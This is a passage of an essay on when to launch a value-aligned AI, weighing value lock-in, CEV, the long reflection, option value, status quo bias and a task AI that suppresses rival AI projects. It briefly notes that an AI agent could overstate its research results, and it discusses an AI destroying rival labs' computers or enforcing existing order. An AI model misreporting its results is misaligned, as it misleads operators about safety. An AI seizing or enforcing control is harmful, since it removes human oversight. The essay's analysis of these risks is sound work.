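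A value-aligned AI could lock in values without anyone intending it. Its makers would want it to keep its goals and resist tampering, and those same qualities would preserve any error in the goals. CEV offers some protection, because its goal already includes what people would want after learning more. But it does not protect against errors in how the procedure chooses whose wishes to count or how it combines them. Cederborg found an error of this sort, the dictator lottery, in Bostrom's parliamentary model while the model was still on paper and the error was easy to fix.

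### Good futures that miss most of their value

The loss can be large even if the values are not monstrous. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, its future will be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would add 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making the future as good as feasible if humanity survives, with the risk unchanged, would add 0.80 × 0.90, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Even raising the future's quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much value as removing the entire risk.

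A future is 10 per cent as good as the best one if it is worth exactly as much as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of early extinction. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious when put this way. They think we should prefer a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of any one of many futures that look wonderful. They add that it might still be wrong to choose such a gamble for other people.

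Their test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways in which this world could still miss most of what was possible:

- It may be far too small. If good lives add up, a galaxy full of them could be billions of times better than one solar system.
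- People may own digital minds as they own software today, and those minds may have much worse lives than they could have had. But if people give digital minds the vote, the new voters could soon outnumber humans and take over, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way.
- People may be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, lives full of struggle and achievement waste resources that could have produced bliss. If knowledge and friendship matter too, a universe of blissful machines is nearly worthless.

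*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the argument, argues that most of these questions have no safe answer that every reasonable moral view would accept. It treats the value of the future as the product of many factors. A civilisation that scored 80 per cent on each of five factors would get 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of the possible value, while one that scored perfectly on four and 5 per cent on the last would get 5 per cent.

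The case for decades of extra moral work depends largely on whether one would risk extinction to improve on the common-sense utopia. Someone who would never take that risk must think that world is already close to the best. If surviving futures were on average 80 per cent as good as the best, and the chance of survival were also 80 per cent, perfecting those futures would add 16 per cent of the best future's value, and so would removing the risk to survival. The two tasks would then be equally important, and the case for the extra work would be much weaker.

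*Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* makes a different objection. Factors between zero and one can never multiply to a negative number, but a civilisation could easily produce a future worse than nothing, for example by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe. If so, some launches that kill nobody would be worse than extinction. This weakens the case for any wait that makes people safer without making them kinder, and strengthens the case for getting the values right.

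The stopping rule can take the quality of the future into account. If V(t) is the expected value of a successful launch, people should launch when

**−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) + V′(t) / V(t) = h**

In the earlier example, safety work no longer justifies waiting after year 29. Another fifty years would lower the chance of survival from 96.2 to 92.4 per cent. The delay would still be worthwhile if it raised the expected quality of the future from 10 per cent to a little over 10.4. That seems a small improvement for fifty years of work, but MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that it may be hard to make the future better in this way.

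### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill want humanity to postpone irreversible decisions until it has a much better idea of what is good. Their main reason is moral uncertainty, meaning that we can be unsure which moral views are right, just as we can be unsure about facts. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill argues for this by pointing out that Aristotle, though brilliant and deeply concerned with ethics, defended slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. Like Williams, MacAskill expects that we are making equally serious mistakes.

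He imagines 10 billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, that is like a young person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years. Under the break-even rule for astronomical waste, a 10,000-year delay would lose only about a hundred-thousandth of the future.

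The background risk is a much bigger problem. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a 10,000-year reflection. Ord therefore wants humanity to reach "existential security" first. *What is existential security?* quotes an example from his book in which the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and then falls by a tenth every century. The chance of surviving all future centuries is then about 90 per cent, whereas at a steady 1 per cent, catastrophe would come after 100 centuries on average. Critics such as Hanson and Felix Stocker doubt that anyone could make the world that safe without first taking the decisions the reflection is meant to postpone.

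An interim stage would not have to last that long if a value-aligned AI could do most of the thinking after its launch, as it would under CEV. But MacAskill says that telling an AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He would prefer that AI systems supply arguments while people make the judgements and gradually hand decisions over to the AI, perhaps over a very long time.

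CEV is less reckless than the order MacAskill describes, because the AI would defer to what people would want rather than act on its own theory of ethics. But it would still act on conclusions that no living person has reached. How long to wait therefore depends on how much of the reasoning people want to see for themselves, and on whether they could still correct the AI after launch. If they could, they would need to settle much less beforehand.

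### When the option is worth keeping

Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s. *Option value, an introductory guide* traces one version of the concept to 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. A government unsure whether to flood a valley for a dam can still build the dam next year if it waits, but it cannot get the valley back if it builds now and regrets it. This gives it a reason to wait even if the dam looks slightly better today.

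Waiting to launch has option value if the choice stays open, people learn something relevant to it, and those in charge act on what they learn. Suppose today's best guess about values has an even chance of being right, and a launch is worth 100 with the right values and 10 with the wrong ones. Launching now is then worth 55 on average. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 97 per cent chance of surviving a thirty-year wait. If people were certain to find the right values and use them, waiting would be worth 97. If they learned nothing, it would be worth about 53. Waiting matches launching now if there is about a 4 per cent chance that people both find the right values and use them.

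This low threshold, which makes waiting look easy to justify, depends on the assumption that waiting can only improve the decision. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that people find and use the right values, and a 5 per cent chance that worse people take control and make the future worthless. Waiting is then worth slightly less than 53, which is worse than either launching at once or learning nothing.

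People may lose the ability to choose long before the launch. Colonists could claim star systems that are easy to defend and keep them indefinitely. People could design children or digital minds to share their views, or alter themselves so that they can never change their minds. Forethought also describes how a short hold on power can grow. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure another forty. The operators would have to stop anyone, including themselves, from doing these things, without letting the rules they use become another lock-in.

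Winston (2023), in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, objects that the people who most need better judgement are the least likely to use it. Winston was responding to the claim that humanity should survive now because it can decide later whether its future is worth having. In the worst futures, nobody in charge would have the motive or the ability to stop. Lukas Gloor, quoted in the post, adds that if wise and modest people do control the future, most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided.

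The same objection applies to an interim stage. Careful operators would use thirty years well, but they would also be fairly careful if they had only three. Careless operators would waste the time, but they would presumably also launch a bad AI on the first day, so a delay would not make their launch worse unless they also grew more powerful or more corrupt. Decent operators who are badly mistaken but willing to listen would gain the most. The value of an interim stage depends more on how likely such people are to be in charge than on whether it lasts thirty years or fifty.

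One commenter on Winston's post doubts that even thoughtful people would choose well. Many people value retribution, or would accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, and they might still hold these views after long reflection. Giving them time to become more certain doesn't help someone who strongly disagrees with them.

### Whether longer thought brings agreement

Nearly everyone today wants people to be healthy, free and reasonably rich. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that this agreement tells us little about where longer thought would lead. Health and money are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims can all pursue them. Once everyone has enough, someone who values pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want will start to pursue different things. Similarly, two people who set out from the same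 spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

The essay adds an argument that does not depend on whether moral facts exist. If they do, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it won't want to act on it. If they don't, people who start from different feelings have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has had.

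People may also decline to follow their own conclusions. Even if you suspected that after countless years of ethical thought you would no longer give your partner's interests special weight, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

MacAskill and Moorhouse now estimate that a surviving civilisation would achieve 5 to 10 per cent of the best future's value. MacAskill's earlier estimate was under 1 per cent, and he raised it partly because people who disagree can trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want as many happy beings as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. They could make this deal without agreeing about morality, but it works badly between groups that both want as many galaxies as they can get. Someone could also extort a larger share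 by threatening to create things that others find horrible.

The operators could therefore spend the time working out fair terms for a bargain, with a way to stop threats, instead of trying to find the right values. For this to work, a wide range of people must still hold some power when the bargaining starts. An interim stage that left every decision to a handful of operators could lose most of the gains from trade, however long they thought.

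Lasting disagreement would also limit an AI built on CEV. If people's views diverge as they think longer, the AI would keep everyone safe and leave the contested questions alone. It would be unlikely to impose a terrible future, but it might achieve only a small part of what MacAskill hopes for.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) doubts that people's main problem is a lack of time to think. Dai thinks people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, care a great deal about status without admitting it, and fall for plausible arguments. Dai's examples of overconfidence include MIRI in its early years. More time, or help from AI, might not fix any of this. Dai still hopes that a very long process will work, because people have somehow made moral progress over thousands of years. Dai doesn't want anyone to gain the power to derail that process.

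Ord replied that this is close to how he sees the long reflection. He expects people to get there if they avoid the traps and continue for long enough, ideally thousands of years. Forethought is less impressed by past progress. We learned our values from the society that history produced, so history would naturally seem to have been heading towards them. The movements that ended many old wrongs also relied on victims who could protest, which is impossible for chickens, people who don't yet exist, and digital minds designed never to complain.

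People could still learn something during the delay. Some moral disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or logic, which people could correct without agreeing on anything deeper. Finding one serious error in a plan for CEV could be worth decades of delay, even if philosophers never agreed. So the case for waiting is strongest if the goal is to find mistakes, weaker if it is to work out a bargain, and weakest if it is to find a single answer that everyone would accept.

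### Whether AI could shorten the wait

If safety work went faster, people could launch a safer system sooner. In the 29-year example, suppose AI helped researchers halve the launch risk every year instead of cutting it by a tenth. The best wait would fall to about 7 years, and the launch risk at the end of that wait would be about 0.14 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent.

AI already does some intellectual work at this sort of speed. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, AI agents have settled hard problems in days. The checking matters as much as the speed, because a reliable checker lets agents try a huge number of ideas and discard the wrong ones without human help.

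Open-ended research has no such checker. An agent that invents a new training method has to run experiments to find out whether it helps, and each one takes time and money. If the agent overstated its results, operators who relied on them could think a launch was much safer than it was.

Alignment is harder to check than a training method, because a value-aligned AI would have to keep acting on its values in situations unlike any in its training or tests. AI could run the experiments faster, but if good laboratory results are weak evidence of behaviour outside the laboratory, more of them will not lower the launch risk by much.

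Moral questions have no proof checker. A computer can test whether an argument is consistent, and AI could correct many of the factual mistakes behind moral disputes. But when a valid argument has an appalling conclusion, someone has to decide whether to accept it or reject a premise, and no experiment can settle that. People could train AI to produce arguments that human judges find convincing, but Dai warns that people are easy to manipulate with plausible philosophy. Fast progress towards agreement might then mean only that the AI had become more persuasive.

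People would also need time to absorb the arguments. Forethought expects AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. But the person would still have to understand the result or take it on trust, and the essay compares explaining it to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. Ord would rather use narrower tools during the reflection, such as theorem provers and Wikipedia. These tools would save less time but leave the judging to people.

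AI might therefore speed up safety work much more than moral thought. After seven years, the operators could have a system that was very unlikely to kill anyone and still not know which values to give it. Further safety work would then no longer justify a delay. If the background risk were 0.1 per cent a year, they should wait another year only if they expected the delay to improve the future by more than about 0.1 per cent.

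## Whether preserving the world as it is favours present arrangements

Whoever commands a task AI has to tell it what to leave alone as well as what to stop. When Wei Dai compared several ways AI might turn out well, one critic gave the example of operators asking for the power to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, with as little disruption as possible to the current world order. The critic thought competent and careful operators could end the danger this way without depending much on their own wisdom afterwards. Dai had rated this plan as depending heavily on the people in charge, and had also warned that AI could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up.

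The critic sensibly ended the order with a request to interpret it as intended, because "the current world order" is ambiguous. It could mean who rules and who owns what on the day the AI starts work, and preserving that might require the AI to put down revolutions. But it could also mean the course politics would take if nobody used AI to steer it, and then the AI would have to let revolutions happen.

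On either reading, the order invites an objection:

1. Keeping the world as it is is a choice.
2. The world as it is contains grave wrongs.
3. The people who would decide to wait suffer least from those wrongs.
4. So the wait favours the people who choose it.

The first premise is clearly true of anything the task AI could safely do. If it could cure malaria and its operators tell it not to, they have chosen to let malaria continue. The premise is less clearly true of the wrongs that only a value-aligned AI could end, because the operators can't simply choose a world without those wrongs. They can only choose to launch an AI that might end them and might kill everyone.

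Hardly anyone would deny the second premise. The third is likely but needs a qualification. The operators would all be human, and probably healthy adults in a powerful country, but they would also grow old and die. A sixty-year-old who votes for a fifty-year wait would almost certainly die before the launch. Still, the operators' interests differ from other people's. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, note that people who care little about the distant future might want to postpone superintelligence until they are about to die, because its arrival could briefly raise the risk of death. A healthy ruler of forty could therefore have a selfish reason to wait for decades, even though it would be in the interest of her citizens in hospital to hurry.

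Even if all three premises are true, waiting might still be right. A doctor who earns more for each day a patient stays in hospital may be correct that the patient is too ill to go home, but her financial interest is a reason to get a second opinion. Similarly, the operators' interest is a reason to check whether they would judge the same way if they were not already comfortable.

### The reversal test

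In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a test for status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of customers with reliable service chose what they already had, and so did 58 per cent of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6 per cent in either group chose what the other group had.

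Asking the people who are worst off may not settle whether preserving the world as it is favours present arrangements, since they might prefer a bad arrangement because they are used to it.

The test applies to anything that can go up or down. Bostrom and Ord's example is a safe treatment that raises human intelligence. They ask people who think the results would be bad overall whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. People who say that this would be bad too are claiming that the present level is better than anything just above or below it. This is rarely the case, so they should explain why it is the case here. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely reason for their view.

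Nobody thinks that more malaria deaths would be better, so operators who decline to reduce them need a reason. They would have a good one if a system that understood infection well enough to help could also design a plague. A promise not to disturb the current order is a poor reason, because it only restates the preference for keeping that order.

Operators who plan to launch in thirty years may think that both twenty and forty would be worse, but this need not show a bias towards their existing plan. If they chose thirty by comparing the gains in safety with the background risk, that comparison explains why thirty is better than either. The test would show such a bias only if they kept the date after the figures had changed.

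Reversing the situation raises a harder question. Suppose that a value-aligned AI is already at work and somebody proposes switching it off for ten years so that people can think further about its values. In the earlier example, this AI prevents 90 per cent of deaths and the task AI only 20 per cent, so about 43 million more people would die each year. Most people would surely refuse. Yet many of them might accept a ten-year wait before the launch, which would leave the world in much the same state for just as long.

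People who would keep a running AI but not launch a new one could have a good reason. An AI that has run for years without disaster is probably safe, so switching it off would give up a benefit that people already have, whereas launching a new one risks disaster. This launch risk is an extreme case of what Bostrom and Ord call transition costs. In their example, few people doubt that the metric system would be better for the United States, but switching to it might cost more than it is worth.

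A test for bias must compare launching the AI with leaving it running at the same risk. Suppose somebody launched the AI yesterday without permission. It has done nothing important yet, and experts think it still has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the same as with a proper launch. Someone who would have refused to launch it at that risk should now want it shut down. If she would leave it running merely because it is already running, she is biased towards whatever is already happening, and her earlier preference for waiting may have come from the same bias. She would not be biased if her reason for leaving it running was that she thought the shutdown itself was dangerous.

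Someone who would switch the AI off in both cases passes the test, no matter how many people die as a result. Bostrom and Ord say something similar about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to parents designing their children. He seems to think parents already have too much control, so he is not treating the present amount as ideal.

Irreversibility is a weaker defence here than it first appears, because the question depends on the AI having a working off switch. With such a switch, the launch can be reversed unless the AI kills everyone before anyone can use it. If the switch doesn't work, we can't infer anything from a refusal to use it.

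Bostrom and Ord add a version they call the double reversal test. In their story, a poison in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison disappears. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to stop people from becoming cleverer. If so, there is a strong case for giving people the treatment even if there had never been any poison.

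The same reasoning applies to malaria. Suppose a new strain doubled the number of deaths, and the operators used the task AI to develop a cure that brought deaths back down to today's level. If the new strain then died out, the cure would keep working and deaths would fall to almost none. No operator would withdraw the cure to restore the usual death toll. So they should develop the cure now, unless developing it is dangerous.

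The reasoning does not carry over to the value-aligned AI. Bostrom and Ord assume that their treatment is safe. An AI launched in an emergency might kill everyone, and people can later decide whether to keep it only if it did not, so their wish to keep it is little evidence that the launch was a good bet. Bostrom and Ord also warn that their test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, and few changes could be larger than this one. The test therefore counts more strongly against operators who leave a safe cure unused than against operators who postpone the launch.

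### A preserving system in 1800

Suppose the British government had owned a task AI in 1800 and ordered it to suppress rival machines while disturbing existing arrangements as little as possible. The people giving this order would all have been free, but slavery was legal in Britain's colonies and in much of the United States, where that year's census counted nearly 900,000 enslaved people.

If the AI preserved the world as it is, which people stayed free would depend on when it was switched on. Had it defended the state of things in 1800, it would have defended slavery in Jamaica. It would also have defended the freedom of people in the French colony that became Haiti, who had already freed themselves from slavery in a revolt, and it might have stopped the army that Napoleon sent there in 1802.

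If the task AI had only suppressed other machines, history would have gone on much as it did. Britain ended slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888, through petitions, revolts and war. But the AI's operators could have prevented any of these changes, and planters with friends in Parliament would have asked them to. An order to leave politics alone protects the oppressed only as long as the operators want to follow it.

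They would also have had respectable reasons to go slowly. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade "gradually", and British ships carried slaves legally for another fifteen years. Planters pointed to ruined estates and lost trade, which are real transition costs. But the owners would have borne most of those costs, while the enslaved suffered from the delay. Operators who appeal to transition costs should therefore say who would bear them.

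An earlier section suggested that operators might take on only jobs that nearly everyone endorses. In 1800, this rule would have allowed them to improve Edward Jenner's new smallpox vaccine but not to act against slavery, at least if slave owners had a say. The rule limits how far operators can impose on people who disagree with them, but it also lets people who profit from a wrong block efforts to end it.

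### Who gains from an earlier launch

Bostrom's timing models treat the world's population as a single average person with 40 years left. Bostrom points out that people's interests actually differ a great deal. The old and the sick may die during a wait. The poor and miserable have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. His basic formula gives these best waits for people with different numbers of years left, if the launch risk falls by a tenth each year:

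| Years left without the AI | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | at once | at once | 1.9 years |
| 10 | at once | 4 months | 4.8 years |
| 40 | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 60 | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 17.2 years |

At a starting risk of 50 per cent, a dying patient should want to launch the AI today, while a healthy student should want to wait until she is in her thirties.

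Improving quality of life also raises the acceptable risk. If the choice is between launching now and never, an AI that adds only 20 years of life is worth a risk of up to 33 per cent, but the limit rises to 83 per cent for someone whose life would also become four times as good.

Many people think society should give extra weight to the worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Suppose that half of all people have 10 years left, the other half have 60, and the risk starts at 50 per cent. If everyone counts equally, the best wait is about 4.2 years. If each year of life counts double for those with less time left, the best wait falls to about 2.4 years. Poor countries have younger populations, which could favour a longer wait, but Bostrom replies that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

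All this assumes that "worst off" means having the fewest years left. Someone might think instead that the old are fortunate because they have already lived so long. Bostrom asks us to imagine a child of 10 and a young adult of 20 who will both die at 30 without a drug, when there is only one dose. The child does not seem to have a stronger claim just because it has lived less so far. He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. By that measure, the worst off in rich countries are people of about 80, who can expect the shortest lives overall because they have missed the medical progress that will help the young and have not survived as long as people of 100.

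The result changes if about seventy years of life are enough. On this "full cup" view, an old person gains little from extra centuries, while a launch might deprive a child of the seventy years she is due. If we ignore the people with 10 years left in the example above, the best wait rises from 4.2 to 12.7 years. Even that is too short on this view, because most of what the young stand to gain is also extra centuries, which count for little.

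Bostrom rejects the full cup view. He thinks people find it attractive because old age now brings pain and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for these patients underestimated how much they wanted to live. This is good evidence against letting healthy operators decide for old people that they have lived long enough.

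The poor would gain from an early launch only if the benefits reached them, so they should not necessarily support one. Bostrom leaves aside how people would share the benefits, though he mentions that citizens of the leading country might do better than others. The gains from a task AI could also be unequal. If a new drug reached the rich first, some operators might want to hold it back. Bostrom and Ord ask in reply whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read when only elites had schools.

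None of these calculations includes animals. A chicken on a factory farm lives for about six weeks, so none alive today would be alive for a launch even a year from now, and a ten-year wait would outlast more than eighty generations. If we count only existing creatures, chickens therefore lose nothing from the delay. If we count every chicken that will live during the wait and give priority to the worst off, chickens should be among the highest priorities. But chickens cannot protest, so the operators could easily run an interim stage without hearing from anyone on their behalf.

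### Who is responsible for the harms that continue

The operators might say that they did not cause malaria or build the factory farms. Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people. He may drive past one person who needs help, but he may not run over someone trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five live in either case.

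The distinction between causing harm and allowing it shields the operators from some blame, but only while they have something more urgent to do or a good reason to fear that the remedy would do harm. Someone who could safely save a drowning child and does nothing is not excused because he didn't push her in. Bostrom and Ord also mention omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harm that comes from doing nothing to a smaller harm that comes from acting. They accept that the difference between acting and allowing might matter morally for reasons other than consequences.

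A task AI that carries out a pivotal act intervenes, because it stops other people from building AI. Jeff McMahan describes a man who leaps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put there. If an enemy pulls the net away, most of us would say that the enemy killed him. Suppose that a foreign laboratory is about to launch an AI that would cure a dying woman, and the task AI destroys the laboratory's computers. The cure was not yet in place, as the net was, but the task AI's operators stopped the people who were bringing it, so they can't say that they merely let her die.

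The operators could defend blocking the laboratory's AI by saying that it was dangerous. If it would probably have killed everyone, they were right to stop it. This is a much better defence than claiming to have done nothing, but it requires evidence about the projects they block, and it weakens if they make people wait too long. Suppose the laboratory's launch had a 60 per cent chance of killing everyone. In Bostrom's basic model, people alive at the time could still expect to live another 560 years on average if it went ahead. If the operators blocked it and launched a safer AI after 11 years, the average would rise to about 870. If they made everyone wait a century, it would fall to about 150.

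Blocking a dangerous project can be in the interest even of people who lose a cure as a result, provided that a safer launch comes while they are still alive. If the interim stage lasts longer than that, its operators impose a loss on the living for the sake of later generations. They may be right to do so, but they are responsible for that loss in a way that a bystander would not be.

They would be more plainly responsible if the AI enforced present arrangements directly. An AI that sank the boats of escaping slaves because escapes disturb the current order would do harm by any account.

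### Reasons to keep what exists

Some preferences for the status quo may be reasonable. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one, and so treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty. Cohen also thinks that things can matter because of their special relation to us, and that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything.

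Cohen's bias towards existing things has limits. As Bader (2013) explains it in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, we should replace a thing only if the gain in value exceeds the extra weight we give to what already exists. If a statue is worth 100 and gets an extra 20 for existing, its replacement must be worth more than 120. Cohen calls this bias "an expensive taste" because people who have it knowingly give up some value.

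Even if a value-aligned AI could replace our languages, cities and customs with better ones, Cohen's view gives us a reason not to hurry. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a bias towards what already exists can be fully rational, so the reversal test may sometimes flag people who have made no mistake.

But Cohen's argument covers only good things, so it gives no reason to preserve slavery or malaria. It also applies to people, who are irreplaceable and among the most valuable things that exist. Tens of millions of them die each year, so keeping the world as it is would be a poor way to preserve what is valuable in it. Nebel's own version makes this clearer because it rests on concern for beings whose lives can go well or badly. On that version, preserving people, and perhaps animals such as chickens, would take priority over preserving institutions.

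Bader raises a difficulty about timing that closely fits the two-stage plan. If something will replace a valuable thing whatever we do, Cohen's bias applies to both the old thing and its replacement, and it is unclear whether cherishing the old one means delaying the change. The interim stage is supposed to end in a launch, so people who accept the plan can't rely on Cohen to show that the launch should come later. His argument gives them more support on what the AI should do afterwards, since an AI that respects people's attachments might leave the languages and cities alone.

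Cohen's rule also protects whatever exists now, even if it displaced something better. Nebel imagines that scholars own a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and could get the lost original only by destroying the one they have. The rule gives them a reason to keep the fake. Similarly, an order that protected present ownership would protect an army's ownership of land it had seized the year before.

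Bader shows that trying to fix this with a matching bias against existing evils would lead to absurd results, so it is safer to count evils at their actual value. Suppose an existing evil is worth −10 but counts as −15 because it exists. Replacing it with one worth −12 would look like an improvement. The new evil would then count as −17, so replacing it with one worth −14 would also look like an improvement, and so on until everyone was miserable.

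Many attachments are more ordinary than one to a statue. People take out loans, learn trades and raise children on the assumption that the world will stay roughly as it is. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people grow attached to the things that make up their lives, including some of no great value, and that breaking those attachments is painful. The pain counts whether or not the thing was worth much. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows that even people who want to bring about as much value as possible can explain many of Cohen's cases if a thing's history is part of its value.

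These are good reasons to warn people about a change, make it gradually and help those who lose by it, but weaker reasons to keep an unjust arrangement. When Britain freed the slaves in its colonies, it paid their owners £20 million for the property they had expected to keep and paid the slaves nothing. Settled expectations tend to be worth most to people who are already well off, so operators who give great weight to those expectations will favour the same people again.

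### A temporary advantage or a permanent one

The best reply to the objection is that a rushed launch could favour present arrangements far more than waiting would. An AI launched in 1800 by people who thought slavery was natural might have preserved it for ever. Slavery lasted in the Americas until 1888. If civilisation continued for a thousand years after 1800, waiting would have meant 88 more years of slavery, while launching with the wrong values would have meant a thousand. Launching would have led to fewer years of slavery on average only if the chance of the wrong values was below 8.8 per cent. If civilisation continued for ten thousand years, that chance would have had to be below 0.9 per cent.

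If an AI had been built while slavery was legal, its chance of ending slavery would have depended on whom its makers consulted. It might have ended slavery on its first day if they had asked what everyone, including enslaved people, would want after learning more, but it might not have if they had asked only people who could vote. Makers today could repeat the mistake by leaving out animals or digital minds.

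The reply also holds only if wrongs can end during the wait. The years up to 1888 were full of strikes, escapes and uprisings, and a machine that prevented them would have made a temporary wait as bad as a permanent mistake. So the reply supports an order that only stops dangerous AI and leaves everything else open to change, including the operators' own position, rather than an order to preserve the world.

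Even with the better order, the wait would have done nothing for a woman enslaved in Brazil in 1800, who would have died decades before she could be free. If the launch carried no risk of killing her or making her life worse, a 10 per cent chance that it would free her would have been better for her than a wait that certainly would not free her. The operators might still have been right to wait for the sake of the many people who would live after her. But they could not have told her it was for her own good, and they would have owed her whatever help the task AI could safely give in the meantime.

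## Whether a temporary stage would end

The arguments for a patient interim stage depend on it ending with the AI's launch. If it never ends, nearly all of the future is lost, so on an impersonal view even a one-in-30-million chance of that is a greater expected loss than a thirty-year wait.

By Bostrom's definition, a permanent stage would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named* uses the term "stagnation risks" for dangers that leave people alive but permanently destroy humanity's potential, and argues that their badness depends more on one's ethics than the badness of extinction does. If the stage left ten billion people living in peace and good health around one star for ever, someone who thinks such a future could hardly be better would see little loss. The loss would look far larger to someone who also values how many people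 get to live, because on Bostrom's figures for biological people, a settled supercluster would hold ten trillion times as many.

An overrun loses little by itself. But with a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving an extra thousand years. If that risk never falls and humanity keeps postponing the launch, some other catastrophe will eventually destroy it. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, even a launch with a 95 per cent risk of extinction would then be better than never launching.

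### A world that gets used to waiting

Hanson (2021) argues in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* that when millions of people make small choices that push in the same direction, the result can be very hard to undo within a few decades. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, for example, but getting rid of the cars would now mean rebuilding most suburbs. Hanson thinks that preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, and that whoever had this control could fairly be called a "world government".

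Ord wants only "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Such constraints might prevent a war, but if Hanson is right, they would not keep humanity's other options open for centuries.

Hanson also expects that people living under such a government would grow used to a static world of debate, and that many would come to see it as proper or even ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so, and the regime might last forever.

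This change in attitudes could make the interim stage permanent. If the chance of a launch is a steady 5 per cent each year, the stage lasts 20 years on average and is certain to end eventually, unless a catastrophe comes first. But suppose the chance is 50 per cent in the first decade, 25 per cent in the second, and keeps halving each decade after that, because people are growing attached to the world they have. The chance that the launch never happens is then 29 per cent.

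Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A task AI that only stops rival AI does something close to this, so his point about world government is a weaker objection to it than to a stage that freezes everything. People could still become attached to the interim stage, and those who have heard for forty years that advanced AI would kill them may never agree to launch one.

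### Choices that come before the reflection

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could begin a long reflection without defeating its purpose. Removing existential risk would probably require a global government or a dominant power with the authority to stop people from acting in their own rational interest. Setting that up would be a momentous and irreversible decision, and people would have to make it before they had done any reflecting.

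The two-stage plan has the same difficulty. Before the pivotal act, somebody must decide who controls the task AI, whom it may watch and which projects it may destroy. Although people can replace melted chips, they may never be able to remove a government whose AI has no rival.

Stocker's argument shows only that some large choices must come first. Deciding who may build AI chips leaves open whether digital minds should vote and what to do with other galaxies. But it influences who will settle those questions, so limits on the operators' power need to be in place from the first day.

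Stocker also asks why people who could work together on philosophy for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. A passage quoted in *peterbarnett's shortform*, a forum thread, describes the aim as "viatopia", a waystation from which humanity can find its way to an excellent future. The passage compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to look around. Travellers come down because they are cold and hungry, but people with cures for most diseases and no wars might be happy to remain in the interim stage.

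### Whether a static society reasons worse

A longer wait would not help if people became worse at ethics during it. Some critics of the long reflection expect this, because contact with reality has kept human beliefs in check. Hunters with false beliefs about their prey went hungry, and companies that misunderstand their customers go bankrupt. These pressures help ethics indirectly by rewarding habits it needs, such as following an argument to its end and admitting mistakes. Without these pressures, a belief may spread because it is fun to hold, or because believers shame everyone who doubts it.

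If the economy also stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense. People would then have a strong incentive to argue that they deserved a bigger share, and in much of the moral debate they would be defending conclusions they had chosen in advance. The critics point to Japan, which shut out most of the world for over two centuries and, as far as they know, made no great intellectual advance in that time.

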